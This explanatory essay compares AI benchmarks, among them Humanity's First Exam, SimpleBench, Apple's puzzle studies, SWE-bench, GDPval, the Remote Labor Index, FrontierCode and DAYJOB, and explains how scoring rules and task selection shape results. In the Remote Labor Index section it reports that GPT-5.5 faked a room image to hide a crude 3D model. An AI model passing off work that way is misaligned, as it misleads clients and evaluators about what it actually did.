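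4. They wrote four variants of each seed, changing details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each variant had to make at least one of seven models fail. This produced 315 complete families.
5. Four people tried each seed without tools. The researchers kept the 251 families whose seed at least three of the four people solved.
6. An audit removed another 115 families because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, unreliable grading or variants that changed the task.
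7. They dropped one variant from each of the remaining 136 families, which left 544 questions in families of four.

One question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The failure filtering in step 2 was much milder than the rule for Humanity's Last Exam, which required nearly all the filter models to fail. Five models with four tries each make 20 attempts, so a question that every model gets wrong only 3% of the time would still have a 46% chance of producing at least one failure (1 − 0.97²⁰). Some questions that passed the step 2 filter may therefore be ones that models already answered correctly nearly every time.

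The audit removed 46% of the families that people had found easy. This high share fits the tendency of failure filtering to collect faulty questions along with hard ones. The last step also made the exam slightly harder, because if the audit had flagged no variant in a family, the researchers dropped a redundant variant, the one that models passed most often.

Future editions will probably rely on a wider search for failures. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) reports that Google is offering $50,000 in prizes to members of the public who submit everyday questions that models still get wrong. The contest runs until 15 December on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions.

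### How 97% becomes 86%

Eighteen models answered every question six times, without web search or other tools. None was among the seven models that the questions had to trip up, but the researchers used answers from evaluated models in the audit and in choosing which variants to drop. The top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, so the exam was nearly saturated at release by the usual measure, pass@1. The same five averaged 85.8% on the exam's main measure, which Kelly and colleagues call family pass^4.

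The family measure estimates how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times. The estimate uses six recorded tries at each question. Suppose a model gets three of the questions right every time and the fourth right in five tries out of six, making one mistake in 24 attempts. Only five of the 15 ways to pick four of the six tries at the fourth question avoid the mistake, so the model scores 33% for that family.

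Small error rates compound quickly under such a rule. If a model has a 97% chance of being right on each attempt and its mistakes are independent, it gets four attempts in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and sixteen in a row right 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The measure requires sixteen right answers, but the top models' average of 85.8% is close to the figure for four because strong models tend to repeat their mistakes. If a model always gets the same 3% of questions wrong, asking each question four times lowers its score no more than asking it once, so errors compound only across the four different questions in a family.

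The table shows this for six of the models.

| Model | Single attempts right (pass@1) | Right at least once in four tries | Right in all four tries | Whole family right in all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
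| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra loses only 0.4 points when it has to be right in all four tries instead of one, so it is hardly erratic. It lost most of its family credit on roughly a dozen questions that it got wrong almost every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite loses 31 points on the same comparison, so it often answers the same question correctly on some tries and wrongly on others. Across the 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the lost family credit to questions that a model never got right and half to inconsistency.

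They also conclude that leading models rarely fail elementary tasks for lack of ability, because these models solved nearly every family at least once. That is weak evidence, since a model that got one of a family's four questions right would count as able to solve the family even if it could never solve the other three. The pattern of mistakes supports their conclusion better. Among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any mistake had mistakes on only one of the four questions. For example, a model that miscounts the objects in one picture usually counts them correctly in similar ones.

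Models from different companies often fail the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused few errors. That variant may contain something that confuses current models, or it may be less clear than its builders thought. It passed the builders' audit, but the independent human testers had tried only the seed questions.

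Visual mistakes account for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models, including misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounts (23%). An AI judge classified the errors, and a second judge from another company put the visual share at 72%. The share is high partly because 58% of the exam's questions include an image, but the top nine models also did worse on those questions, with family scores of 64% to 89%, against 83% to 97% on text-only questions.

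Readers can easily mistake the family score for an ordinary error rate. Faisal (2026) wrote in the news article *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time". That model, GPT-6.2 Astra, failed on 2.2% of its attempts. The 8% is roughly how often it would make at least one mistake in 16 attempts at a family of questions.

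### People's mistakes on the same questions

People also make mistakes on the exam. The human testers worked with pen and paper and typically took about a minute per question. They got 80.3% of their attempts right on the 315 candidate seeds and 90.8% on the 136 that were kept. Twelve of the 18 models scored above 90.8% on single attempts, even though the builders had kept questions that models failed and most people solved.

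The comparison is rough because people tried only the seeds, while the models also answered the variants. The selection of seeds also inflates the human score. The builders kept seeds partly because at least three of four people had solved them, so a new group would probably do slightly worse because of regression to the mean.

Kelly and colleagues did not measure people on all 16 attempts. If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each question in a family correctly and always repeated the same answer, their family score would be about 68%, lower than the scores of the ten best models. The true score could be higher if people corrected a slip on the second try, or lower if they made a new one on the fourth. Still, people are unlikely to score 100%, although the phrase "easy for people" may suggest that they would.

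People and models differ more in which questions they get wrong than in how many. On the candidate seeds, people did worst on mathematics and rule-following (76%) and best on images (84%). Models had the opposite order on the final seeds, with 98% on mathematics and rule-following and 83% on images. Across 19 narrower skills, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Logical deduction was the hardest skill for people, but models almost always got it right. When a question asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty.

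Human ability would also look jagged if it were measured against a model's. A benchmark that requires questions to be easy for people and hard for AI reveals only one side of the difference. Its builders could have built an equally accurate test from questions that models always answer correctly and people often miss, but nobody would find the models' success shocking.

The exam shows that a high pass@1 score can conceal repeated mistakes on particular easy questions, and that smaller models are often inconsistent. It doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use because, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge, they chose tasks to expose blind spots instead of sampling everyday queries uniformly. Even the 2.2% error rate comes from questions that had already caused at least one model to fail.

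### SimpleBench

SimpleBench is an older, text-only test of everyday reasoning. Its 213 questions cover space and time, social situations and tricks of wording, and each has six possible answers, so guessing yields about 17%. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the test's builders wanted questions that were relatively easy for people but challenging for the models of the time. Philip, who created the test and runs the video channel AI Explained, at first wrote that smart high school students could score over 90% while frontier models got less than 50%. Nine people who tried some of the questions averaged 83.7%.

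The models' disadvantage did not last. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the SimpleBench ranking with 76.4% by November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 81.9% in June 2026. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* then still put people ahead of every tested model, but only 1.8 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. A model guide from Tabbit gives Claude Fable 5.1's score as 86.6%, above the human average, but cautions that the nine people tested are a very small sample. Differences of two or three points in either direction therefore mean little.

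Claude Fable 5.1 also had a family score of 49.7% on Humanity's First Exam. Its rates of correct single answers on the two tests were nearly the same, 86.6% and 85.7%, but a reader could conclude from one test that the model has more common sense than people, and from the other that it fails half of all simple tasks. Most of this apparent contradiction comes from the scoring rule.

### Apple's altered problems and larger puzzles

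Two papers by researchers at Apple systematically changed familiar problems instead of collecting questions that models had failed. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) started with 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. It turned each into a template with changeable names and numbers, and used the templates to make 50 versions of the test. If a model understands a problem, replacing Sophie with Maria or 31 with 47 should have little effect on its accuracy.

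Most of the 20 or so models tested scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, which suggests that they had partly memorized the originals. GPT-4o's score barely changed. The paper also stressed that each model's score varied from one version to the next, by more than 12 points for Google's small model Gemma 2 9B. Chance alone could explain a spread of that size. If a model is right 80% of the time, its scores on tests of 100 equally hard questions have a standard deviation of 4 points, so its best and worst scores on 50 such tests would typically be about 18 points apart. Real questions differ in difficulty, which reduces the spread somewhat.

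Another experiment, which added a remark that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, produced larger drops. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five from the total. Scores fell by up to about 65 points, and o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time, dropped from about 95% to 77%. The researchers suspected that models were copying patterns of reasoning from their training data and could not reason logically. The drop shows that irrelevant details misled the models, but it does not prove the broader claim, particularly as the researchers gave no human scores for comparison and schoolchildren also tend to use every number in a word problem.

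Humanity's First Exam offers some evidence about later models, because it also varies names, numbers and wording. GPT-6.2 Astra's family score was 98.3% on 40 families of mathematical and rule-following tasks, so small changes rarely mislead it on these tasks. Some models still have the older weakness. In 8% of the exam's wrong answers, models accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with an altered condition.

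The second Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), compared models that reason step by step before answering with similar models that answer directly. The reasoning models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on. The researchers tested the models on four puzzles whose size they could increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

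Models without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but worse on medium ones. On large puzzles, both kinds solved none. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their length limit. Supplying the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. The paper concluded that these models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

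Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and listed the model Claude Opus as first author. The reply made three objections:

- **Output limits.** Writing out every move for a large Tower of Hanoi takes more text than the models could produce. Some models stated that they were stopping for this reason, and the scoring counted that as failure.
- **Unsolvable puzzles.** In one puzzle, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists. The models received zero for failing to find one.
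- **The form of the answer.** When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

Lawsen later said that he had meant the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. Its objection about the river puzzle is still correct, so failures on those larger instances don't count as evidence. The output limit explains only some of the failures on the disk puzzle. A 15-disk solution has 32,767 moves and would not fit, but models were already failing at around eight to ten disks, where the solution would fit. The program shows that a model knows the method, which is in many textbooks, but not that it can follow the method step by step for a thousand moves.

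*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reran both puzzles. Models solved solvable versions of the river crossing with more than 100 pairs. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when the researchers let them solve it in stages. The river crossing failure therefore came from the test, while the Tower of Hanoi failure was at least partly real.

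The Tower of Hanoi failure may reflect unreliability more than an inability to reason. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve the puzzle without error in 77% of attempts with eight disks, 36% with ten, and almost never with 15. Its score would collapse even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same, so a collapse alone does not show that a model has stopped understanding the puzzle. Unreliability cannot explain some of the Apple results, however, such as the shrinking amount of reasoning.

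In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues) described a way around the problem. The researchers split a 20-disk puzzle into its 1,048,575 moves, ran a small model repeatedly on each one, and chose the answer by vote. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake. Software around a model can therefore make it far more reliable, provided its errors are mostly random and someone can divide the task into small steps.

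### How much rare mistakes matter

Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's advice to benchmark builders, compares models' mistakes on questions like the car wash one to human cognitive biases, since models often make them because they don't reason carefully. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly failed his favorite GSM8K question, but people get it wrong too. Burnham has the impression that such questions are getting harder to find, and he points to rising scores on SimpleBench. He expects these mistakes to matter little in practice, because a model is more likely to detect and correct them during a larger task.

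Humanity's First Exam gives this view mixed support. Its builders still found enough failures for 315 question families between May and July 2026. By November, the best models were correct on at least 96% of attempts at the surviving questions, which means many of those failures were short-lived.

The exam compares different amounts of reasoning before an answer, though it does not test whether models catch mistakes during longer work. Letting Gemini 4 Carbon reason at length instead of briefly raised its family score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%. On images, the score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Burnham's expectation is therefore more plausible for slips in text than for misread pictures when the model has no other information to contradict its reading.

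Kelly and colleagues, by contrast, argue that these mistakes matter a great deal, because people can use AI for critical or automated work only if they are highly confident that it will not fail, and a basic slip can ruin a long task. Rojas makes the same point with arithmetic, noting that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. At 97% accuracy per step, failure becomes more likely than success once a task has 23 steps. The calculation assumes that every step is as difficult as the exam's questions, that a single mistake ruins the task and that nothing catches it. Many real tasks give the model a chance to correct its mistakes. For example, if a program fails its tests, the model can check its work again.

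Repeated mistakes are harder to guard against than random ones. Asking GPT-6.2 Astra the same question several times and taking a vote would fix few of its errors on the exam, because it nearly always repeats them. Checking its answers against another company's model would help more, but not always, because different models tend to fail the same questions. In question families that at least three models failed, an average of 61% of the wrong attempts were on a single question. Kelly and colleagues would expect 43% if each model's failures fell on a random question in the family. Tools might catch some of the remaining errors, since a model can use code to count letters.

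How much a mistake matters also depends on the job. In 40% of failed questions, the model's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Such an error hardly matters when counting coffee mugs, but a hospital that used AI to count surgical instruments could not accept it. Before relying on the system, the hospital would need to know the system's error rate on photographs from its own operating rooms, and neither the 97.8% nor the 92.4% figure measures that.

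## Tests drawn from paid work

Benchmarks can also make AI look more useful than it is, because their tasks tend to be tidy and easy to mark. In paid work, clients leave out details, files contradict each other, and someone has to decide whether the result is good enough.

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares the problem to searching under a streetlight, because builders see progress only where it is easy to measure. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) adds that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the test.

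Epoch AI also blames past low expectations of AI. In 2016, researchers working on language models hardly thought of them as doing economically useful work, so they may have settled for simple tasks that were easy to build and mark. If so, their low expectations led to benchmarks that overstated AI's abilities, because models mastered the simple tasks long before they could do the work those tasks stood for.

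Slow economic effects are weak evidence for this view, because companies need time to reorganize around even a very good tool. Several benchmarks now test models more directly by giving them the work itself.

### Software fixes and office documents

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard programming test, consists of 500 problems that users had reported in open-source Python projects. The projects had already accepted a fix for each problem, and a model succeeds if its own fix passes the tests that came with the accepted one. OpenAI made the benchmark in 2024 by having programmers screen part of a larger set and remove tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

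The tasks in SWE-bench Verified were not chosen because models failed them, and screening them raised scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33% of the screened ones. The best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. Many of the remaining tests were unfair, which lowered scores, but models had also seen some of the problems in training, which raised them.

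The tests were also lenient in one respect, because a fix only had to work to pass. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by the evaluation group METR in which models with high scores on such tests often wrote fixes that a project's maintainers would not accept. A score of 80% therefore overstated how much of the job a model had done.

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers office work such as legal briefs and care plans. OpenAI chose 44 occupations that account for a large share of wages in the biggest sectors of the US economy, and asked experienced professionals to write tasks based on their own jobs. Other professionals compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of the comparisons. GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71% that December, and Epoch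 AI considers it to have reached parity with industry experts.

Epoch AI thought that if any benchmark could give early warning of job automation, it was this one, but models matched the experts within months while the economic effects of AI stayed small. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives a likely reason. The tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so a high score doesn't mean that a model could do the whole job.

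### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the two organizations that built Humanity's Last Exam, released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark contains 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects came from 358 verified freelancers. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

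The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on projects that professionals completed for clients, rather than on puzzles written to defeat a model. A project counts as automated if human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. When the benchmark launched, the best system automated 2.5% of the projects.

That pass mark is close to GDPval's, but the scores were very different. GPT-5 won or tied about 39% of the comparisons on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index it completed 1.7% of the projects, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*. Much of the difference is probably because GDPval consists largely of documents, while many of the freelance projects require design, video or 3D software, which AI agents handle badly. *Beyond the Hype* states that AI agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks". That was roughly true of these 240 projects, but GDPval's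 tasks can also be done remotely.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score reached 15.8% in July 2026, or 38 projects, up from six. (Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.) Claude Fable 5 set the record, but some of the rise came from a better setup. Each agent could work for up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticized its drafts as a demanding client would.

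The center also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human judges. It adjusted the AI judge to match human ratings of older models, then tried it on two new models.

| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it made them look two to three times as capable as they were. For one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a room, and a judge had to open the 3D file to see that the model itself was crude. This is some of the best evidence that convenient grading overstates AI capability, because the projects were the same and only the grader changed.

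The results give less support to the idea that exams overstate AI's ability because they are short. Models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, contrary to the assumption behind METR's time horizons, which rate models by the length of the tasks they can complete. The models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

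FrontierCode has a stricter standard for passing than SWE-bench. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, asked more than 20 open-source developers to write tasks for the projects they maintain, and they spent over 40 hours on each task. Some grading criteria are "blockers", which a solution must meet for the maintainer to accept the code. A solution that fails any blocker gets zero. Otherwise its score depends on the number and weight of the criteria it meets.

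One task was to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The program's output was the same, but the code could break if someone later changed where warnings go, so the solution failed a blocker. Under SWE-bench's rule, it would probably have passed.

The first edition, from June 2026, shows how much a model's apparent capability depends on which results a company puts first. Lu and colleagues emphasized the 50 hardest tasks, on which Opus 4.8 led with 13.4%. It scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. These figures imply scores of about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. Lu and colleagues don't explain how they judged difficulty. If they used the models' own results, failure filtering partly explains the low score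 on the hardest 50.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, draws on 55% more projects than its predecessor, version 1.1. It also requires larger changes and has 43% more blockers. Cognition ran the same models on both versions.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
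| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Every model scored lower on the new version, and the weaker ones lost the most. The new version therefore separates models better, but the lower scores aren't evidence of newly discovered weaknesses, because the extra blockers alone could lower a score considerably. If a model has a 50% chance of clearing every blocker on a task, and the task gets 43% more blockers of the same kind, its chance falls to about 37% (0.5¹·⁴³), assuming its failures are independent. The published scores don't show how much of the drop came from the extra blockers rather than harder tasks.

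The best score has since risen a little. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

### The pass mark as a choice

The strictest of these tests is Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), whose tax edition came out on 27 October. Tax experts turned situations from their work into 50 assignments with a median of 30 files. Other experts checked that each assignment was correct, complete and solvable. A model might have to read a photographed receipt, or use a work log to find that a company that thinks it operates only in Alabama has had crews in five states.

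An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the assignment's grading criteria. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts, which was still the top score on Surge AI's ranking in November. The pass rate doesn't show whether the failed attempts met 94% of the criteria or 40%, a difference that would matter to an accountant who planned to correct the draft.

An invented example shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose each assignment has 20 criteria, and a model has the same chance of meeting each one. The table gives the share of attempts that two such models would pass.

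| Criteria needed to pass | Model that meets 90% on average | Model that meets 80% on average |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 12% | 1% |
| 19 (95%) | 39% | 7% |
| 18 (90%) | 68% | 21% |
| 16 (80%) | 96% | 63% |

The second model gets four-fifths of the work right but passes 7% of the time at DAYJOB's threshold. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the hardest assignments, which makes the effect smaller, but strict grading can produce a low score even when no one has selected tasks that models fail.

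A strict threshold may still be right. A tax return with one serious error can cost a client a lot of money, and a reviewer who has to find that error may save little time by using AI. But criteria differ in importance. In one assignment, a woman asks whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered that she would qualify for a tax break on either date, but in all five attempts it failed to mention that she could lose the tax break if the sale slipped past August 2027. A good adviser would mention the deadline, though a client who sold on either planned date would lose nothing by not hearing about it.

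Other tax tests give a very different impression. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, July 2025) found that leading models calculated fewer than a third of simplified federal returns correctly. By September 2026, the testing company Vals AI had retired its *TaxEval* question set as saturated. That month, models also did very well on PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench*, where they work out the taxes and benefits of 100 US households.

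| Test | Task | Best score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxCalcBench | Calculate a simplified return | under 33% | July 2025 |
| TaxEval | Answer tax questions | 80.4% | September 2026 |
| PolicyBench | Give exact tax and benefit amounts | 95.0% | September 2026 |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Complete a client's assignment | 10.8% | October 2026 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 92.1% on PolicyBench and 10.8% on DAYJOB: Tax, so someone could accurately report either that the model gets nine in ten tax amounts right or that it fails nine in ten tax assignments. The tests measure different things, and neither score shows what share of tax work AI can do.

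Test results also depend on the tools a model is given. Accounting Today's *'AI can't do accounting' benchmarks are asking the wrong question* objects that tests like TaxCalcBench make a model do the calculations without the tax software a real firm would give it.

Surge AI and Scale AI sell training data to AI developers. Both have a commercial reason to publish tests that leading models fail, because each failure suggests a need for more expert data. OpenAI, which built GDPval, sells models, so it has the opposite interest. These interests may affect which fields, thresholds and subsets a company publicizes, but they don't make the results false.

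### Low scores on work and on exams

Employers learn more from an AI's failure on a freelance project than from its failure on a question about hummingbird tendons, because somebody wanted the project done. Low scores on work tests are therefore a better guide to what AI can be trusted to finish alone. They are not a much better guide to general ability, because a model fails a project whether it produces nothing useful or a draft that a professional could fix in ten minutes.

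A low score also doesn't mean that people would do better. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) describes a study by Mercor, another company that supplies AI developers with expert data. Mercor gave 12 licensed accountants simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. They averaged about 37%, while Claude Opus 5 got 100% on all 20 of its attempts. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants.

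Barton attributes the low human scores partly to how Mercor had developed the tasks. The task writers set out to stump models and kept adding details that were easy to overlook. One missed number could ruin the whole answer, so the tasks at first exaggerated AI's weakness. Models then became very good at catching such details, and the tasks began to exaggerate AI's strength, because they tested what it does best and left out talking to clients and asking colleagues for help.

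Low scores on work tests can go out of date as quickly as those on exams. On Surge AI's healthcare assignments, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 11.2%, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, scored 48.3%. In July, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work from the University of California, Berkeley. Snorkel AI, a data company, now lists a best score of 45.9% on a revised edition. The editions differ, so the comparison is inexact, but a reader who remembers the headline probably underestimates current agents.

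### What a random sample of work would require

None of these benchmarks can show what share of work AI can do, because none is a random sample of work. Drawing such a sample requires a list of work, such as the US Department of Labor's O*NET, which divides the economy into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared O*NET with 29 benchmarks of practical work and found at least five test items for only 924 of the tasks, about 5%. The benchmarks covered lawyers' tasks well but barely covered those of legal secretaries. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

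That estimate is probably too high. Mercor considered only a small selection of benchmarks and left out saturated ones, so work that AI already does well could look untested. A random sample would have to keep such tasks. It would also need to:

- weight tasks by the hours or wages that go into them, so that a rare task doesn't count as much as a daily one;
- include the files, tools and colleagues that a worker would have;
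- have ordinary workers do the same tasks under the same conditions;
- use the pass mark that an employer would use, and publish how close the failures came.

A random sample of 400 tasks would give a margin of error of about five percentage points. Drawing a fair sample is harder than choosing its size, because companies rarely share confidential files, and much of the list is physical work that a language model can't attempt. Counting that work as failure would fairly measure how much of the economy AI could take over, but it would understate how good AI is at office work.

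*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using such a sample. Mertens and colleagues derived more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET and collected over 60,000 ratings of AI's work from people experienced in the relevant jobs. They found that AI was improving gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. That fits the earlier arithmetic, in which steady progress can appear as a jump when a test's items are equally hard. But they included only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so their sample leaves out much of the work where AI is weakest.

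Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that it is a mistake to build a benchmark around each sector's share of the economy. They expect AI to earn most of its early revenue in a few valuable fields, such as chip design and finance, so they test those and omit government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12%. Their choice of fields makes sense for tracking the leading models, but the score can't be used to estimate how well AI performs across the whole economy.

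An employer can get a narrower answer by testing AI on its own work. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave AI agents three tasks from his job: rebuilding an interactive website, writing an article and moving a finished article onto two publishing sites. The agents failed all three, but Ho had picked tasks he expected to be difficult for AI. In October his colleagues tested AI on a larger set of Epoch AI's regular tasks, including graphic design and research planning, and judged the results by the standards they set for staff. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The models had improved in the meantime, but the two results don't show by how much, because the tasks were different and the new score gave partial credit. An employer who wants a fairer estimate could draw tasks at random from last month's work, including the easy ones.

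## How the benchmark histories compare

Ten well-known benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 had first scores ranging from 0.26% to 97.8%. The table gives the time from each benchmark's release to scores of 50% and 90%.

| Benchmark | How its builders chose tasks | First score | Best later score | Time to 50% | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (January 2025) | Expert questions that nearly all the filter models failed | 8.0% | 56.8% without tools | 15 months | Not reached |
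| Humanity's First Exam (November 2026) | Easy questions that at least one model missed | 97.8% | | At launch | At launch |
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI | 20% | 98.5% | 5 years | 5 to 7 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Harder puzzles that people had solved | 3% | 95.8% | 9 months | 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games that people had finished | 0.26% | 81.2% | 5 months | Not reached |
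| SimpleBench (2024) | Questions meant to be easy for people and hard for AI | 41.7% | 86.6% | Under 2 years | Not reached |
| GLUE (2018) | A varied set of language tasks | 70.0 | 88.4 | At launch | Not by July 2019 |
| SWE-bench Verified (August 2024) | Real software problems, screened for fairness | 33% | 80.9% | Under a year | Not by February 2026 |
| GDPval (September 2025) | Office tasks written by professionals | Just under 50% | 71% | 3 months or less | Not by December 2025 |
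| Remote Labor Index (October 2025) | Real freelance projects | 2.5% | 15.8% | Not reached | Not reached |

The 20% score on ARC-AGI-1 comes from a competition held the year after the benchmark's release. The first system to pass 50% on ARC-AGI-2 used added software. The ARC-AGI-3 figures are for the standard setup; GPT-6 Astra passed 90% on the adapted setup within about five months. A score of 50% on GDPval means rough parity with professionals.

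### Filtered and unfiltered tests

Of these ten, only Humanity's Last Exam and Humanity's First Exam kept individual tasks because models had failed them. SimpleBench and the ARC tests relied mainly on their builders' judgement of what models would find hard. The last four benchmarks in the table consist of general language tasks or paid work, and AI did not have to fail a task for it to be included.

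Benchmarks built with a failure filter didn't consistently start with lower scores than those built without one. Humanity's Last Exam, which had a filter, started at 8%, but ARC-AGI-2 and the Remote Labor Index started lower without one, so hard tasks or strict marking are enough to produce a low first score. Humanity's First Exam had a filter so mild that the best model started near 98%.

Scores also did not rise fastest on Humanity's Last Exam, the strictly filtered test. Between o1 and Claude Mythos Preview, the odds of a right answer on it doubled about every four months. They doubled about every three months on the Remote Labor Index, every six on SWE-bench Verified and in less than two on ARC-AGI-2. These rates are rough. The rise on Humanity's Last Exam looks too fast because o1 was one of the models used to filter its questions, which lowered o1's score. Faulty tasks held down later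 scores on SWE-bench Verified, and practice on similar puzzles probably raised scores on ARC-AGI-2. The comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering because only one of the ten tests was strictly filtered.

### A study of 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger set of 60 text-only benchmarks. It recorded 14 properties of each, such as age, size and who wrote it, and looked for those associated with saturation.

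They measured saturation with an index that runs from 0 to 1, calculated as follows:

1. Take the gap between the best score and the fifth-best score.
2. Estimate how large a gap chance could produce, using the standard error √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n], where s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and n is the number of items.
3. Divide the gap by the standard error to get R.
4. Calculate the index as exp(−R²).

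The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues called a benchmark saturated if its index was 0.7 or above. For example, if the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 87% on a test of 400 items, the index is 0.92.

The result depends heavily on using √n in step 2. Ordinary sampling theory would use n, which would lower the index in this example from 0.92 to 0.17. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate. They grouped benchmarks into five levels of saturation, and only 18% stayed at the same level when they used n instead. Most of the others moved to a neighboring level, and the benchmarks' order changed little.

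The index also does not measure how high the scores are. On a test of 120 puzzles where the best model scores 3% and the fifth-best 1%, the index would be 0.89, even though the models fail nearly every puzzle. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and distinguish such stagnation from saturation near the maximum score. A high index therefore means a benchmark has stopped separating the leading models, whether or not they have mastered it.

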